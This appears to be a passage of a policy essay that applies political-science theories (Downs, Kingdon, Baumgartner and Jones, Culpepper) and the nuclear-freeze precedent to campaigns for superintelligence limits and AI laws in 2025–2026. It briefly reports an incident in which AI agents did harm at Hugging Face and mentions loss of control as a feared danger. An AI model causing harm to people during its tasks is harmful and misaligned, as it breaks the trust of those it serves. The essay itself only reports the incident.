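Alarm about superintelligence fitted the pattern Downs described until early 2025. It rose after ChatGPT, and by the Paris summit governments preferred to talk about opportunity. But political attention to AI rose again in 2026, and the share of Americans who feared for humanity had never fallen, so the pattern no longer held. Downs allowed for some of this. He thought people lose interest in a problem once it is no longer exciting, and AI companies keep releasing more capable models. He also expected old problems to regain attention when attached to newer ones, much as warnings about superintelligence did alongside complaints about data centres.

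Superintelligence also fits the theory awkwardly, because Downs had in mind problems such as poverty, which harm a minority and which most people ignore. The harm that campaigners predict from superintelligence has not happened yet and would affect everyone.

His claim about institutions has some statistical support. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during the peak of public concern or soon afterwards. In the areas that allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. This suggests that public attention has effects that outlast it, although reorganising an office does not necessarily solve a problem.

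The organisations that remain may not be the original ones. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which led President Johnson's war on poverty and still existed when Downs wrote. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and its successor closed in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme the office had launched, continued after both were gone. The US AI Safety Institute has so far followed a similar course, losing its name and part of its purpose, but its staff still test models.

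Public support can also outlast attention. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that by the end of the 1970s few Americans still named pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but surveys that repeated the same questions found lasting support for protecting the environment. If fewer voters named AI as a top issue, that would therefore not show that voters had stopped wanting limits on it.

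### Kingdon: policy windows

John Kingdon set out a theory of when policies advance in a 1984 book. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals developed by experts and others, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy can advance when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". A "policy entrepreneur" helps by investing a great deal of time in connecting a favourite solution to a current problem.

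California's SB 53 fits the policy-window model well. Scott Wiener was the policy entrepreneur, Governor Newsom's experts supplied a proposal he could accept, and Newsom had good political reasons to sign something after vetoing the earlier bill. In Washington a year later, the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the problem and several members had bills ready, but the president opposed strict limits. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut" by 16 September. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who was trying to pass a short bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them too.

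Signé describes a later version of the theory that separates the window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from the window for adopting it. The bills in Washington and London to ban superintelligence reached the agenda but were not adopted. Signé also cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that whether a focusing event opens a window depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

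The theory's weakness is that it is easy to apply after the event, when a bill's success or failure can be taken as proof of whether the window was open. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that many studies fail to define and measure its main concepts consistently. The theory is more useful as practical advice. A group that starts drafting after a disaster will probably be too late, so ControlAI was sensible to write a British bill before finding anyone to introduce it.

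### Baumgartner and Jones: long stability, then sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones write that most issues in American politics develop routinely most of the time, but that dramatic changes also happen regularly. This pattern, which they call punctuated equilibrium, depends partly on policy monopolies, in which a small group controls both how people understand an issue and who decides it. Their best-known example is American nuclear power. A circle of supportive officials, legislators and companies ran it for years, until critics took their case to the courts, regulators and state governments in the 1970s.

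On this theory, federal policy on frontier AI could stay much the same for years and then change very quickly, as Aroneanu expects. The events of 2023 to 2026 can't confirm or refute this. There has been no such change in Congress, but the theory doesn't specify when one would come, and four years is short compared with the fifty or so that researchers usually study. The theory also assumes that there is an established arrangement for outsiders to break up, and AI policy was barely old enough to have one.

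The theory fits the states less well, because they advanced in fairly small steps, with New York and Illinois passing laws much like California's. But it helps explain why campaigners went to the states at all. Baumgartner and Jones use "venue shopping" to mean moving an issue to whichever institution is most likely to be sympathetic.

### Culpepper: business does best when few people are watching

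In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Pepper Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan. His main finding was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." The political scientist Mark Smith similarly found that the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, American Affairs reports. He looked at more than two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position.

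The record best fits the theory that companies tend to lose when the public is paying attention and do better when it isn't. Technology companies lost nearly every local vote on data centres, where public anger was strongest, and they lost 99–1 in the Senate when they sought to stop states from passing AI laws. They did much better on the details of SB 53, such as audits and which employees count as whistleblowers, which very few voters could have followed.

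It also weakens the third premise. A law may remain in force after public attention falls, but companies regain influence over how officials interpret and amend it. For example, officials can raise the threshold for reporting incidents without anyone outside the industry noticing.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) argues that companies have structural power, which comes from a government's dependence on their investment and requires no lobbying. President Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market, according to AP, so AI companies can count on some protection from him however unpopular they become. But Culpepper also thinks that business loses influence when it is divided. After the financial crisis, British banks each began to fight for their own interests once they saw that harsh reforms were coming. AI companies are already divided, since Anthropic asks for binding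 rules that some of its rivals have opposed.

### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable modelled its campaign, which will cost at least $1 million, on the American movement to freeze the nuclear arms race. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, began that movement in April 1980 with a four-page proposal. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union each to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons if the other did too.

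The idea of a nuclear freeze spread through churches, unions and professional associations. By the end of 1981 the campaign had tens of thousands of activists in 43 states, according to Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011). On 12 June 1982 about 750,000 people rallied in New York's Central Park, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, cites a Newsweek poll from that March in which 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign. Polls on superintelligence have found about the same level of support, and the answers are probably the same mixture of firm opinions and ones formed on the spot.

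| Date | Vote | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Referendum in three Massachusetts senate districts | Passed | Advisory |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives, on a freeze | Failed by two votes | None |
| November 1982 | Referendums in nine states | Passed in eight | Advisory |
| December 1982 | Congress, on the MX missile | Refused money to start production | Delayed the missile |
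| 4 May 1983 | House, on a freeze | Passed, 278–149 | Non-binding, and the Senate never agreed |
| Late May 1983 | House, on the MX missile | Released money for testing | The missile went ahead |

Nearly all the nuclear freeze movement's victories were advisory. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had amended the House resolution at the last moment so that any freeze would end unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The exception was the vote on the MX missile, which *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) describes as the first defeat for a modern president over a major weapons programme. But Congress had only delayed the funding, and many members who voted for a freeze in early May also voted for the missile a few weeks later.

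Reagan had planned to raise annual defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986. Peterson writes that the nuclear build-up continued unabated. Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which went further than a freeze by abolishing a whole class of missiles.

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for this. Lawrence Wittner gives it a great deal, while Paul Lettow emphasises Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012), from a website sympathetic to protest movements, credits the freeze with creating the conditions for Reagan to negotiate. Peterson objects that Wittner overlooks the movement's failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when the treaty was signed.

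Maar bases his case for the movement on White House memos. One adviser called the issue perhaps the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Another argued that the White House had to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which Maar thinks took away the campaign's momentum. He concludes that the freeze's success undermined it, because politicians borrowed its popular language and then diluted its meaning.

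The memos are strong evidence that the movement changed what the White House said, but much weaker evidence that it helped bring about a treaty signed five years later, which also required a Soviet leader willing to make concessions.

Peterson writes that the White House also used abortion and school prayer to separate religious conservatives from the secular activists who ran the campaign. An administration that wanted to break up the alliance between Sanders's supporters and Bannon's could easily find similar issues.

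The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. Nuclear weapons existed, and people had seen what they did to Hiroshima. Two governments owned nearly all of them and could count each other's missile silos by satellite. AI is being developed by private companies in several countries, and although satellites can find a large data centre, they can't show what its computers are doing. American and Soviet officials were already negotiating over missiles, so public pressure could influence existing talks, whereas the American and Chinese governments have only just announced a dialogue about AI.

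The public had no use for nuclear missiles in daily life, but half of Americans say that AI is good for them personally, so they would lose something from a halt to AI development, at least future improvements. AI campaigners have one advantage in that the heads of the leading companies have publicly called for a slower pace, which missile manufacturers never did. But the nuclear freeze campaign could bring hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets, and no protest about AI has come close to that size.

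### What stands in the way of a federal law

The AI industry started spending on the midterms early. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta separately committed about $65 million to state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. By these figures, Leading the Future alone raised about six times what Anthropic gave, but the figures predate most of the campaign and don't show what either side had spent by November.

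The industry's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, largely on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. This tactic gets around Culpepper's finding because a company can punish a candidate over an issue without drawing voters' attention to it. Even so, Scott Wiener, an advocate of regulation who wrote both of California's bills, won a House seat. Spending may have more effect on legislators who see it and decide not to introduce a bill, but nobody can count how many do.

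The main argument against strict limits is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States will lose its lead and the world will get dangerous AI anyway. This is a serious objection to a one-sided pause, but a much weaker one to audits or incident reports, which would take up little of a large company's time.

The administration's policy is also hard to reconcile with the argument. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Both parties' House leaders now support tighter controls on chip exports. If such controls slowed Chinese developers, they would make it safer for American developers to be cautious, so a law motivated entirely by rivalry with China could still help campaigners.

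Divided government may be the largest obstacle. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree before a bill could reach Trump.

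### The midterms and the next Congress

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, but the result alone is weak evidence about the politics of AI, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters cared more about the cost of living. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and nearly all the local measures against data centres passed, but neither the poll question nor the measures were specifically about superintelligence.

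The clearest promise Democrats have made is to hold investigations. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that printing all the subpoenas would take new forests. The planned subjects include AI companies, data centres and chip exports. Investigations suit a divided government because they don't need the president's signature. They could reveal details of safety incidents that companies would rather keep private. They also keep public attention on AI, though they can't themselves require companies to change anything.

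A few incoming members of Congress want much more than oversight. Crowell & Moring report that Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, supports a ban on superintelligence, and that William Lawrence, a new representative from the same state, opposed a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development. More than two dozen House members from both parties, about 6% of the chamber, have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

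The leaders have committed to much less. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to be Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Baumgartner and Jones describe this sort of struggle over who decides an issue. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said where he stands. Neither he nor Jeffries appears to have promised a vote on banning superintelligence, and AP found no consensus on which core ideas a final law on frontier AI should contain.

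### What voters' concerns are likely to produce

Voters' complaints about data centres will probably produce laws about data centres. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only plausible action before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. Six days after the elections, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres. This was a procedural vote by the outgoing Senate, but the majority exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. No bill on frontier models has had comparable support.

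Such a law could even reduce the pressure for other laws. If companies paid for the electricity their data centres use, many people who now object to the data centres might stop, and companies could build more of them. The concern that AI is too powerful would remain, but it would lose the support of the angry residents who have given it much of its political weight.

Concern about jobs has a similar problem. Senators have proposed a fund for retraining workers and a commission on the future economy. Both are reasonable responses to unemployment, but neither would limit what companies may build. Schiff found that Congress listens to the public mainly on economic questions, which also suggests that laws of this kind are more likely.

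Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the framework the White House sent Congress in March. According to AP, the framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Loss of control is not on that list, so the bill most likely to win Trump's signature might leave out the danger campaigners care about most.

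Voters' everyday concerns could still affect superintelligence in two ways. Limits on data centres, whatever the reason for them, would slow the training of powerful models unless companies could build elsewhere. Members of Congress could also add rules for frontier models to a popular bill on electricity or chips. The second is probably more promising for campaigners, because such rules would apply to data centres anywhere in the country.

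### If superintelligence does not arrive on time

Attention also depends partly on forecasts. If 2027 ends without the superintelligence that *AI 2027* forecast, opponents of regulation will say the warnings were hype, and some worried people will lose interest. Sam Altman's "few thousand days," written in September 2024, allowed more time. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032.

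Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, compares promises of superintelligence to those of fusion energy in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025). He writes that fusion researchers at least know what they are aiming at, while it is unclear how anyone would measure a superintelligence. He worries most that governments and investors might meanwhile take money from clean energy, education and climate monitoring on the assumption that a superintelligence will soon solve everything, and that society would already have changed by the time it failed to appear.

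Without a measure of superintelligence, a missed deadline may also be hard to recognise. A company could call its latest product a superintelligence and be right under some of the looser definitions. People who found that the product was only a very good assistant might then conclude that superintelligence had never been worth fearing.

Some laws would survive a loss of public attention better than others. A ban on superintelligence might look pointless if ten years passed without anyone building one, even if the ban was the reason. The duties in SB 53 depend on a developer's computing use and revenue, so they apply whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. New incidents would also keep some attention on AI, since agents can do harm while still far from superintelligent, as they did at Hugging Face.
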